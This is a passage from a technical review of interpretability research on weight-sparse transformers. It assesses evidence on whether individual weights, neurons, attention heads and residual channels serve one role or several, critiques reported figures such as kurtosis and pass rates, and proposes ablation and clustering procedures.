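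Inverse adds very little information beyond recovery, although it is meant to catch predicates that are too broad. If removing the weight at one position affected only the prediction at that position, the effects would add up, and recovery and inverse would always sum to 1. Attention can carry effects to later positions, so the sum isn't always exactly 1, but it is close in many of the reported cases, such as 0.94 and 0.07, 0.34 and 0.65, and 0.27 and 0.73. A predicate that is true everywhere has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, which is a perfect score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore add a coverage cap, which excludes any predicate true at more than half of all positions.

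The cap also limits how high a random predicate can score. A predicate that is true at a random 30% of positions recovers about 30% of the effect and scores about 0.3, so random predicates under the cap score at most about 0.5, well short of the 0.75 needed to pass. That threshold is still fairly low. A predicate that is true on 45% of the text and recovers 75% of the effect passes, even though the weight's average effect per token is then only 3.7 times as large where the predicate is true as where it is false.

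A predicate can also fit quirks of the text used to write it. To guard against this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divide the corpus into 12 slices. They write and select the predicate on one slice, test it on a second, and then on the other ten. The "robust" rate counts a weight only if its average score on those ten slices is reliably high.

They applied the test to Gao and colleagues' Python model and to two models by Drori, one sparse and one dense, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same corpus of simple stories. They also tested Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, for comparison. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed, with standard errors.

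| Model | Same text that produced the predicate | One new slice | Robust over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 ± 3.9 | 35.3 ± 3.9 | 15.0 ± 1.7 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 ± 1.5 | 17.2 ± 1.4 | 9.6 ± 1.1 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 ± 1.4 | 9.0 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 0.6 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

In the fairest comparison, between the two Drori models, the robust rate is about six times higher with sparse weights. The gap widens on new text because many dense weights pass by chance. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persists when the text changes, compared with 47% in Pythia.

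Two abstracts for this study give different figures. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new slice. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

The robust rate is the best one to quote, though its exact level is uncertain. If the errors in the table are ordinary standard errors for a proportion, the 35.3% for Gao and colleagues' model comes from about 150 weights and the 15.0% from about 440, so some of the drop could come from a different sample. Using a different language model to write the predicates changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had to test the Python model on a public collection of code because its training data is not public.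 This may have lowered the model's rate, since Lin and colleagues had trouble with unfamiliar words in ordinary code.

These rates are limited evidence about reuse, because a weight with two unrelated uses can pass the test. Some of the predicates are lists, such as "the token is *th*, *ode* or *b*", and a list can join contexts that have nothing in common. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does in those contexts. For a weight that passes with a list, one could check whether removing the weight has the same effect in each part of the list.

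Failure also doesn't show that a weight has several uses. The 85% of weights that fail in Gao and colleagues' model include many whose effect is too small to measure reliably. Among weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter pass in the sparse models. Other failing weights may have one clear use that depends on something a short function of nearby tokens can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

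Recoveries above 1 deserve more attention. They mean the model does better with the weight present only where the predicate is true than with it present everywhere. In one case recovery is 1.22 and inverse is −0.22, so on the remaining text the weight does harm equal to 22% of its net benefit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat recoveries above 1 as numerical noise when the weight's effect is tiny, and they read negative inverse scores as a sign that the predicate has found a real, localised effect. But interference, where a connection helps in one context and hurts in others, would also produce this pattern. Testing whether the harm persists on new slices would help distinguish interference from noise.

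### Three cases that look like reuse

The rates count weights, so they don't directly measure the reuse of units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examine several units one weight at a time, and some of these units seem at first to have many roles.

In Gao and colleagues' model, neuron 1863 has nine nonzero input weights and responds mainly to numbers. The predicates for those weights fall into several categories, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Each input can activate the neuron on its own, in different texts, which is how a reused neuron would behave.

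The neuron more likely assembles a broad concept, "number", from its parts, because the categories are closely related and the neuron writes to the same channels for all of them. This would be reuse if later units treated one-digit and three-digit numbers in unrelated ways, which the study did not test. Removing the neuron separately on the two kinds of token would settle the question. If the differences between them depended only on how strongly the neuron responds, the neuron would be a graded variable for the length of the number.

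A weight in the string-closing circuit shows how a limited predicate language can make a single role look like several. The weight discourages the model from predicting a closing quote too early, while a string is still open. The best predicate scored −0.98 when predicates could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the previous eight tokens. The same quote mark can open or close a string, so the current token alone doesn't determine whether the weight is useful. One description fits most of the weight's effect when it can also refer to the earlier tokens.

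The −0.98 overstates the difference, however. Randomly choosing half the vocabulary would typically recover much of the effect and score well above zero, so the language model's proposals must have been poor as well as limited. Eight tokens are also too few for long strings. A predicate language that could track whether a string is open would probably do better still.

A neuron that responds to double quotes shows the same limit. Three of its four input weights score 0.99 or 1.00, though one of them has an effect too small to measure reliably. Their predicates describe strings after an equals sign, strings in dictionaries, and strings that begin on a new line. The fourth predicate, for text inside a double-quoted span, depends most on earlier text and scores 0.00. Here too, the different contexts involve the same concept.

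Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim number this neuron 863 and its single-quote counterpart 2790. Gao and colleagues describe a string-closing circuit in which unit 985 responds to both kinds of quote and unit 460 has opposite signs for the two. The two pairs have different functions, so results for one do not carry over to the other.

The hardest case is neuron 2461 in layer 1 of Drori's sparse model, which has 86 nonzero input weights. It responds to verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 weights with the largest effects on any prediction and sorted them into five groups:

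| Group | Weights | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activated by speech verbs | 6 | said, roared, whispered |
| Suppressed by verbs of thinking | 3 | thought, believed |
| Suppressed by modal verbs | 1 | would, could |
| Sensitive to punctuation | 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
| Sensitive to specific words or patterns | 3 | "as", "called out", physical actions |

Most of these functional roles, though described as parallel, are parts of one decision. The neuron's weighted input averages −2.0, where GELU returns about −0.05, and at the strongest negative inputs, around −7, GELU returns practically zero. An input that suppresses the neuron therefore keeps its output near zero rather than giving it a second output. This is composition, because the neuron responds to speech verbs and uses its negative weights to exclude similar words.

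The need to exclude verbs of thinking may be a sign of superposition in the residual stream. If the channels that carry "said" also carry "thought", the neuron needs extra weights to tell them apart. Within the neuron, the best candidate for reuse is the group of specific words. A positive weight for physical actions could activate the neuron in sentences unrelated to speech. The 66 weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not profile each have an effect below the noise level on this text. A set of them acting together in a rare context could still matter, and a test that removes one weight at a time would miss their combined effect.

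### Splitting a neuron by its upstream circuits

In all three cases, the missing evidence concerns what the unit's output does in each context. To collect it, one first needs to assign every occurrence of the unit's activity to a candidate role. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, developed a way to do this for image models. They assume that each role of a neuron has its own circuit of earlier neurons, so they group inputs by which earlier neurons were responsible for the activity. The contribution of an earlier neuron i to neuron k is

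R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i,

which is the earlier neuron's activity multiplied by how much a small change in it would affect neuron k. In a weight-sparse network this is the incoming activity times the weight times the slope of GELU at that point.

Dreyer and colleagues computed the contributions for the 100 images that most strongly activate each neuron and divided the images into a fixed number of clusters, usually two. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image goes to the virtual neuron whose average contributions are closest to its own. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this separated one neuron's images of lipstick from its images of boars, and another's images of printed letters from its images of orcas. By their measure of visual similarity, splitting noticeably improved a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons, which suggests that most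 were already fairly monosemantic.

Grouping by contributions worked better than grouping by the activity of the whole layer. The whole layer responds to everything in the image, so its activity differs between two photographs of vegetation on the horizon if one contains a boat and the other an aeroplane. The contributions include only what the neuron uses. Grouping by contributions can also put together images that share a broad concept but look very different. One neuron responded to toy windmills and dogs' ears, and the contributions were similar for both because the neuron seems to detect triangles.

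PURE has some drawbacks for studying reuse. Its clustering always returns the number of groups the researcher requests. If that number is two, it will split a monosemantic neuron and can merge roles of a neuron that has three. The later method of Bağcı and colleagues avoids this. PURE also starts from the strongest activations, so it too can miss roles in which the neuron activates weakly. And it would probably divide the number neuron into groups for one, two and three digits, because the neuron uses different inputs for each length.

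The number of clusters therefore isn't a reliable measure of how many roles a neuron has. *NeuronScope* finds about 4.5 to 5.5 groups of meanings per neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in smaller Gemma and Qwen models. These figures also come from high activations and depend on how finely the method divides meanings. They could still serve as a dense baseline if someone applied the same method to a weight-sparse model trained on similar text.

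PURE's virtual neurons are more useful when combined with ablation. One would cluster a neuron's contributions over tokens sampled from its full activity range, then ablate the neuron in one cluster at a time and compare the effects. If two clusters separate one-digit from three-digit numbers, the effects should match. This method doesn't require a written predicate, so it can find a role that depends on a string opened 50 tokens earlier, if the information that distinguishes the contexts reaches the neuron through different input channels. If it arrives through one shared channel, the next step is to check that channel.

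## Checking attention heads that change role with context

An attention head attends to different earlier tokens depending on the text, so a value channel can carry unrelated features in different contexts.

### One value channel in two contexts

Value channel *c* of a head contributes

o_c Σ_j A_ij v_jc

to the residual stream at position *i*. Here v_jc is the channel's value at token *j*, A_ij is the share of attention that position *i* gives to token *j*, and o_c is the channel's list of output weights.

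Suppose a program contains an opening double quote and the opening bracket of a list of numbers. One of an attention head's value channels is +2 at the double quote (it would be −2 at a single quote) and −1 at the bracket (it would be +1 for a list of strings). The head has one query channel that is active inside strings and matches quotes, and another that is active between list items and matches brackets. A match scores 4 and anything else scores 0. If we ignore all other tokens, the softmax gives about 98% of the attention to the match.

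| Current position | Share for the quote | Share for the bracket | Weighted sum of the value channel | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the string | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.95 | The type of quote |
| Between list items | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.95 | The type of list item |

Both sums pass through the same output weights to the same residual channels, so a later neuron needs another signal to tell them apart. The head can supply this signal through a second value channel that is +1 at quotes and −1 at brackets. This channel gets the same attention shares as the first, so its output arrives at the same time and identifies which sum the first channel carries.

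*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a head can be polysemantic without any superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head writes along many directions, so it can put unrelated behaviours on different ones, and later layers can separate them using that head alone.

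This matters for sparse networks because a head is a group of units. A head with three roles might use different value channels for each, in which case no channel has more than one role.

### How common are heads with several roles?

The first detailed evidence came from a small dense model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. In 2023, researchers classified about 5 million rows of the attention patterns of one head, head 1.4, on 5,000 texts from the model's training data. Each row shows where the head attends from one position. The researchers labelled a row only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it.

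The head most often attended to the last few tokens. It also performed *induction*, which means finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token after it. Many rows fitted no label, including about 87% of those from a newline followed by three or seven spaces. There the head often attended to an earlier newline with deeper indentation.

The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours and, one position at a time, forced the head to attend only to the start of the text.

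| Behaviour | Correct token ranked first: intact | Ablated | Average probability of correct token: intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Ablating the head did serious damage only at the position where it was performing the behaviour in question. This is good evidence that one head does several jobs the model depends on. But the researchers chose this head because they had already seen it behave in two ways, so we can't infer from this result how common such heads are.

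In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how many of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads have several unrelated roles. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, using the combined outputs of all its heads. Each learned feature is a direction with one segment per head, and the relative length of a segment indicates how much that head contributes. For each head, they read the ten features with the highest contribution from that head. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. They based their estimate of at least 90% on the other 130 heads.

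"At least" is too strong because Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some monosemantic heads, since a more abstract pattern may not show in a small sample of features. The ranking also ignores how often each feature is active, so it may not distinguish a head that almost always does one job from one that does several jobs equally often. A head whose ten features are related may also have other roles.

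An ablation test confirmed one case without using the autoencoder. Head 10.2 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete the random-looking ends of web addresses. On synthetic texts for each task, ablating this head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reported an even more extreme figure, but for a different measure. It divided the attention of each of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads among 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or to tokens 17–64 positions back. In the median head, the largest operation accounted for only 23% of attention, and just one head came close to performing a single operation.

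But many of these operations are defined by distance. A head that always attends to the subject of the sentence has one role, but its attention would fall into several distance bands. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads did almost only local reading. The census is therefore good evidence that heads rarely attend at one fixed distance, but weak evidence that they have unrelated roles.

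### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool for viewing a head's behaviour on a broad sample of text. One head they examined was already known to measure the width of a line by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends between the two tokens of a year, from "776" to "1" in 1776, and between the parts of a long word, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

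The three behaviours might be a single behaviour internally, since different tokens can produce similar activity inside the head. To check, the researchers took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and collected the queries, keys and outputs for each pair. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

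Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, but they use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. The directions with the most variation may not affect the attention scores, and two behaviours may differ only along directions that PCA leaves out. They haven't determined whether this head involves superposition.

Even a behaviour that looks obvious can have unexpected limits. In a test of every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of individual examples had revealed this limit.

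A second head seemed at first to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it also helps with sentiment labels and with dialogue between two speakers. PCA produced one continuous cloud for this head. The head always copies information from the token it attends to, and it seems to choose that token by matching "this content is relevant" with "relevant content comes next".

The features that mark relevant content differ between these tasks and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the answer-selection head's key weights map them close together. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, they found only other features for years. This contrast suggests that the answer-selection head has one broad role. Grouping its contexts by upstream features would probably split that role into many, much as it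 would split the number neuron by number length, but grouping them by the head's own queries and keys avoids this. Luger and colleagues still call a single role only their best guess, because they can't describe it precisely enough to check against every example.

A third head shows why attention shouldn't be classified by tokens alone. In sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. In ordinary text, it also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", which looks like noise or a second role.

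An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The later head was still connecting a place with something that didn't belong with it, but the information about Zambia was at a different token from the one it came from.

### One role spread over several heads

Several heads can also share a single role. In *attention head superposition*, a layer performs more separate attention behaviours than it has heads because the behaviours overlap.

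In a small constructed example, a text contains the token A, and the correct next token is x if the current token is 1, y if it is 2, and z if it is 3. A head's value at A doesn't depend on the current token, so whenever a head attends to A, it promotes the same next tokens in the same proportions. Two heads are enough for all three rules. Whenever head 1 attends to A, it adds 2 to the score of x, −1 to y and 1 to z. Head 2 adds −1, 2 and 1 to the same scores.

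| Current token | Heads attending to A | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Head 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a toy model in which two heads implement five behaviours. The correct token always scores highest, though z receives some unwanted support in the first two cases.

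Heads can cooperate without superposition. In a simpler toy model from Anthropic, one head made a prediction and the other cancelled it when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that the two heads had divided the task into two natural parts.

Another toy model had to predict a token determined by two earlier signals in the text, each numbered 1 to 4. Its two heads learned nearly opposite priorities. The first head attended to signal 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second head's order was 1, 4, 3, 2. If the text contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3, which implied that there was no 2, so it promoted the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attended to 4, which implied that there was no 1, so it promoted the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The only answer that both heads promoted was the one for 3 and 4.

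A single head with at least four dimensions could also solve this task, so the model didn't have to share. But the example shows a limitation of studying one pair of tokens at a time. The meaning of attending to 3 depends on which other signals were available, which the pair alone doesn't show.

The evidence from real language models is mixed. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could use a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads. In the Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition study, about a quarter of the learned attention units were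 spread over several heads.

Spreading alone is weak evidence of superposition, because a layer can spread a few behaviours over many heads without having more behaviours than heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of spreading by splitting the weight matrices of a four-layer model into simple parts that can each extend across heads. Removing one part of the query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had attended strongly to them. They reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers with more computations than heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect that superposition across heads occurs in large models, but know of no confirmed example.

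A transformer can keep processes separate in the residual stream and still use the same attention head for more than one of them. The 2026 workshop paper *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests this with transformers trained on sequences that combine several independent hidden processes, where the correct computation is known in advance. The models represent the processes in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but some heads contribute to more than one process.

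This happens because the task fixes only the sum of what the heads write. If two heads have the same effect on a process, attention shares of 0.6 and 0.2 work as well as 0.3 and 0.5. Each head may therefore look uninterpretable while the sum follows the theory exactly. The paper's proposed measure, *effective subspace attention*, recovers the shared computation by combining the heads' attention patterns with their effects on one part of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse model, then, clean residual channels don't guarantee that the heads are clean too.

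### Heads in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues' attention heads have 16 dimensions, a quarter as many as those in GPT-2 Small. If the attention block is as wide as the residual stream, their typical model has 128 heads per layer, compared with 12 in GPT-2 Small. Having more heads should reduce the need to combine roles in one head, and smaller heads have less room for multiple roles. But the evidence that small heads are more monosemantic is only anecdotal.

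In their models with attention sinks, each head learns a number *b* and computes its shares as

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_im)),

where s_ij is the score for attending from *i* to *j*. If all the scores are far below *b*, the head writes almost nothing. The bracket-counting circuit uses this as a switch. The query of one head in layer 4 carries the nesting depth, so that its scores exceed the sink only in nested lists. With one token to attend to and *b* = 6, a score of 3 gives a share of 5%, and a score of 9 gives 95%.

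Attention to a sink is therefore not an extra role, so a count of roles should leave it out. Dense models use ordinary tokens in a similar way. Oskin found that about 60% of attention in Mistral-7B went to sinks. In the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than removing the head.

The model that closes strings has no attention sinks. In its string-closing head, the key marks opening quotes, the value gives the type of quote, and the query is nearly constant. If the opening quote scores 8 and 99 other tokens score 0, the quote gets 97% of the attention. If the query is zero, all scores are equal and the quote gets 1%.

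A constant query rules out the kind of role change in the opening example, where the query differed between strings and lists. The earlier replacement test supports this on all the training text, because fixing the query at a constant raised the loss far less than setting it to zero. But the test covers only one of the head's 16 query channels. The key could also respond to something other than quotes in contexts outside the task.

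Because the query is constant and the opening quote is still in the text, the head should keep outputting the quote type after a string ends. Yet in the examples that Gao and colleagues show from the full training data, the layer's output on this channel is near zero outside strings. Either these examples miss the tokens just after a string, or something beyond the circuit's nine edges turns the signal off. For example, the head might attend to closing quotes instead, or another head might cancel its output. Task results can't settle this, because the task only tests predictions inside an open string.

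The circuit that tracks a variable's type uses two heads in sequence. Suppose a program begins with `current = set()` and later calls a method on `current`. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` to the `set()` token. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. The query matches the name copied to `set()`, so this head attends to `set()` and copies the information that the variable is a set to the later position. The model can then predict `.add`, which suits a set, rather than `+=`, which suits a string.

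Gao and colleagues inspected the circuit and describe this as what they believe it does. They analysed a version of the task in which the variable is always called "current", so their analysis doesn't show how the head handles other names. A head with 16 key channels can't give every possible name its own channel, but it could represent each name by a different pair of channels, which gives 120 combinations. Any two names would share at most one channel, so a correct match would score 2 and a wrong one at most 1. The head would then be using superposition even though its role is easy to describe.

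*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) describes the same possibility for dense models, where a head can detect more concepts than it has dimensions by encoding each as a sparse combination. One could test for this in the type tracker by changing the variable's name and recording which query and key channels the match depends on. If each channel helps match many unrelated names, the head stores names in superposition. Different heads could also handle different names, in which case the head in layer 6 would stop working for most of them.

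No one appears to have published a count of how many heads have several roles in weight-sparse transformers or in models with sparse attention patterns, though the latter should be easier to check. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added an on/off gate to every pair of tokens in each head of existing models, then trained the models to open as few gates as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention connections, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%.

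On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads of the sparse GPT-2 accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 in the original. This count doesn't show how many tasks each head performs. If the same 9 heads also handle most other tasks, sparse attention may have given each of them more roles. Comparing the heads used for different tasks would be a first check.

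### A procedure for sparse heads

The first step is to run the model on a broad sample of its training data and classify where each head attends, excluding attention sinks. The sample should include token pairs with weak outputs, because Luger and colleagues selected pairs with strong outputs and could have missed weaker roles. Labels should describe the information present at a token as well as the token itself, or cases like "Ivory" and "a" will seem unexplained.

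The next step is to cluster the head's queries, keys and outputs. Each has only 16 channels, so one can cluster on all of them instead of the first few principal components. One should measure the output for each pair of tokens before the model adds up the contributions of different tokens. As with a neuron's clusters, one can then block attention for one cluster of pairs at a time and compare which predictions change.

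The strongest test is to split the line-width head into three heads that each perform one of its behaviours and together reproduce its output. Luger and colleagues propose finding weights for these heads but have not yet done so. The split should be easier in a weight-sparse model, where each new head can start with the few nonzero weights that its behaviour uses. Each new head needs an attention sink, even if the original has none, so that it can stay inactive outside its own contexts.

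A successful split has to reproduce the original output on new text, and removing one copy should affect only the contexts assigned to it. One can then compare the channels the copies use. If the line-width head's three behaviours used separate value channels, the head would be polysemantic but would not reuse those channels. If all three needed the same value channel, that channel would be a reused unit. Showing superposition within the head would still require finding more distinguishable roles than its 16 value channels could carry separately, or showing the equivalent for its queries and keys.

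## Checking the residual stream for spread and reused channels

Every neuron and attention head writes to the residual stream, so each channel has many connections even when the weight matrices are very sparse. In a model with 8 layers, 2,048 channels, attention blocks as wide as the stream and 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, an average channel has about 82 weights writing to it and 115 reading from it.

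The post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that sparse weights naturally give sparse circuits if we treat the neurons and residual channels as the features. That assumption can fail for residual channels in two ways.

The network may spread a feature over several channels. Suppose four channels carry six features, each assigned a different pair of channels, and an active feature sets both its channels to 1. A reader for the feature on channels 1 and 2 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when only that feature is active and 0 when any other feature is active alone. Each feature needs two weights to write and two to read, and the two writers can be in different layers, so no matrix has to be dense. But if the features on channels 1–2 and 3–4 are active together, all four channels are 1 and all six readers respond, four of them wrongly.

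A channel may also carry different features at different depths. For example, the embedding could mark opening brackets on a channel that only layer 2 reads, and layer 5 could then clear the channel and use it for something else. Someone who looked at the channel only in layer 2 would find only the bracket feature.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls superposition in the residual stream *representational* because it compresses features that other parts of the network have already computed.

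### What kurtosis can and cannot show

If only a few channels were active at each token, the network could not be spreading its features widely. Counting exact zeros can't show how many channels are active, because any small write moves a channel off zero. Counting the channels above a threshold gives an answer that depends on the threshold.

Gao and colleagues therefore measure kurtosis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024), which uses it to find outliers in dense models, defines it at one layer and token position as

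κ = mean[(x − μ)⁴] / (mean[(x − μ)²])²,

where x runs over the channels and μ is their average. The fourth power gives the largest channels most of the weight. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of about 3. If only a share p of the channels is active, with normally distributed values, and the others are zero, the kurtosis is about 3/p.

Gao and colleagues compared models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero parameters, out of totals from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion. Kurtosis rose as the number of nonzero parameters fell and as the total grew. Their colour scale for the logarithm of mean kurtosis runs from 2.25 to 4.25. If the logarithm is natural, the scale covers mean kurtosis from about 9 to 70. If it were base 10, the scale would reach about 17,800, which is higher than kurtosis can be when computed across a few thousand channels.

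| A stream of 2,048 channels | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| All channels normally distributed | 3 |
| A third of the channels active, the rest zero | 9 |
| 88 channels active, the rest zero | 70 |
| All channels normally distributed, except for one that is 21 times as large as is typical | 66 |

The last row is a problem, because dense models often have such a channel. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update for each coordinate separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports a direct test on identical 12-million-parameter models. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with plain gradient descent and momentum. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a dense 160-million-parameter model reaches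 an excess kurtosis of 81 because of an outlier that stays on one channel.

Dense models can therefore match the highest kurtosis values on Gao and colleagues' scale without having clean features. Gao and colleagues train all their models with AdamW, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain why kurtosis rises with sparsity, but outliers could grow as the weights get sparser and contribute to the rise. Recomputing the kurtosis without the few largest channels would show how much of the rise remains.

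The measurement also covers only the final residual stream. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves, for random weights, that adding a block's output to the stream does not average away existing kurtosis, whereas mixing all the channels would. High kurtosis in the final stream may therefore have arisen in the first layers, and it is little evidence about the layers in between.

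Even without outliers, kurtosis reflects how many channels are active, not how many features they carry. Eighty-eight active channels could carry 88 features with one channel each or 22 features with four channels each, and the same channels could carry other features at the next token. The result is decent evidence against features spread over hundreds of channels, but weak evidence against sharing within small groups, where Gao and colleagues suspect some superposition remains. It provides no evidence about reuse across layers.

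### The bracket-counting circuit

To learn more, one has to follow particular channels. The best-documented case is the circuit in which Gao and colleagues' model decides whether to close a list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. It has three steps:

- **Embedding.** The embedding of an opening bracket writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711.
- **Counting.** A head in layer 2 adds these three channels together in one value channel. It writes the average of that value over the context to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues call "list depth".
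- **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query. Its attention sink keeps it silent except in nested lists, where it writes a positive value to channel 1079, which promotes `]]`.

The layer-2 head averages over tokens, so channel 1249 carries the share of tokens that are opening brackets. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, and one gives 0.05. But two in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full, unpruned model, where the mistakes closely tracked the magnitude of channel 1249. Gao and colleagues also made the model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

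The channel carries a single graded variable that matches list depth on the task's prompts but differs from it on other prompts, so these errors are not signs of reuse.

The three embedding channels are harder to judge. If only opening brackets write to them, the extra channels are redundant. But if the token for an opening parenthesis also wrote to 759 and the token for a colon also wrote to 826, the network would be storing the bracket in a small superposed code. The layer-2 head could still distinguish the bracket, because only the bracket would score 3 on the sum. Gao and colleagues don't list the other tokens that use these channels, but checking would be easy. With 2,048 tokens, 2,048 channels and 1 entry in 1,000 nonzero, the embedding table has only about two nonzero entries per channel.

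### Is the layer-3 write redundant?

Attention layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, which could be a case of *cross-layer superposition*. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses this term when a few features, active at several layers, together encode one concept.

In a constructed example, layer 2 writes depth plus indentation and layer 3 writes depth minus indentation. Neither layer writes depth alone, but the sum of what they write is twice the depth.

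| Depth | Indentation | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Sum | Sum if one deletes layer 3's write and doubles layer 2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 8 |

Gao and colleagues' test replaces layer 3's write with a linear function of layer 2's. The replacement is perfect if layer 3 only amplifies layer 2. It fails in the constructed example if depth and indentation vary independently and by the same amount, because the two writes are then uncorrelated and the best linear prediction is a constant.

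In the real model, the replacement raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, while setting the write to zero raised it by 0.004. That leaves about 17% of the effect unexplained, though the share could be between 14% and 21% because both figures are rounded to one digit. Gao and colleagues call this comparatively negligible.

The result rules out a layer-3 write that is mostly about something else, but Gao and colleagues go too far in calling it "redundant". Removing a redundant part should barely raise the loss, but removing this one raises it 15 times as much as zeroing the final MLP layer's outputs in the same circuit (0.000269 nats). They suspect that layer 3 amplifies the signal from layer 2, and "amplifier" would be a better name.

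The unexplained 0.0007 nats isn't small either. It is 2.6 times the whole effect of those MLP outputs, and if it all fell on one token in 1,000, it would halve the probability of the correct next token there. For small changes, loss grows with the square of the error, so 17% of the loss corresponds to a typical error about 40% as large as the write.

The comparison with zero also makes the replacement look better than it is. A linear function includes a constant, and the average value of a bracket detector is probably not zero, so the constant alone may recover some of the loss. If freezing the write at its mean raised the loss by 0.001 nats, layer 2 would account for only the reduction from 0.001 to 0.0007. Gao and colleagues don't report how much freezing it raises the loss.

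At least some of the gap has an innocent explanation. In layer 3, one head repeats the layer-2 calculation and another copies the layer-2 result. Suppose the copying head also averages over the context. If the only opening bracket in ten tokens comes first, layer 2 writes 0.1 at the tenth token, and its ten writes average 0.29. If the bracket comes last, layer 2 again writes 0.1 at the tenth token, but its ten writes average 0.01. No function of the layer-2 write at the tenth token can produce both averages.

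The difference would still carry information about how long ago the bracket opened, but it would be a second role only if a later unit used it for something unrelated to counting brackets. Based on the published numbers, layer 3 mainly amplifies, though it could also have a small second role.

### How rescaling can hide superposition

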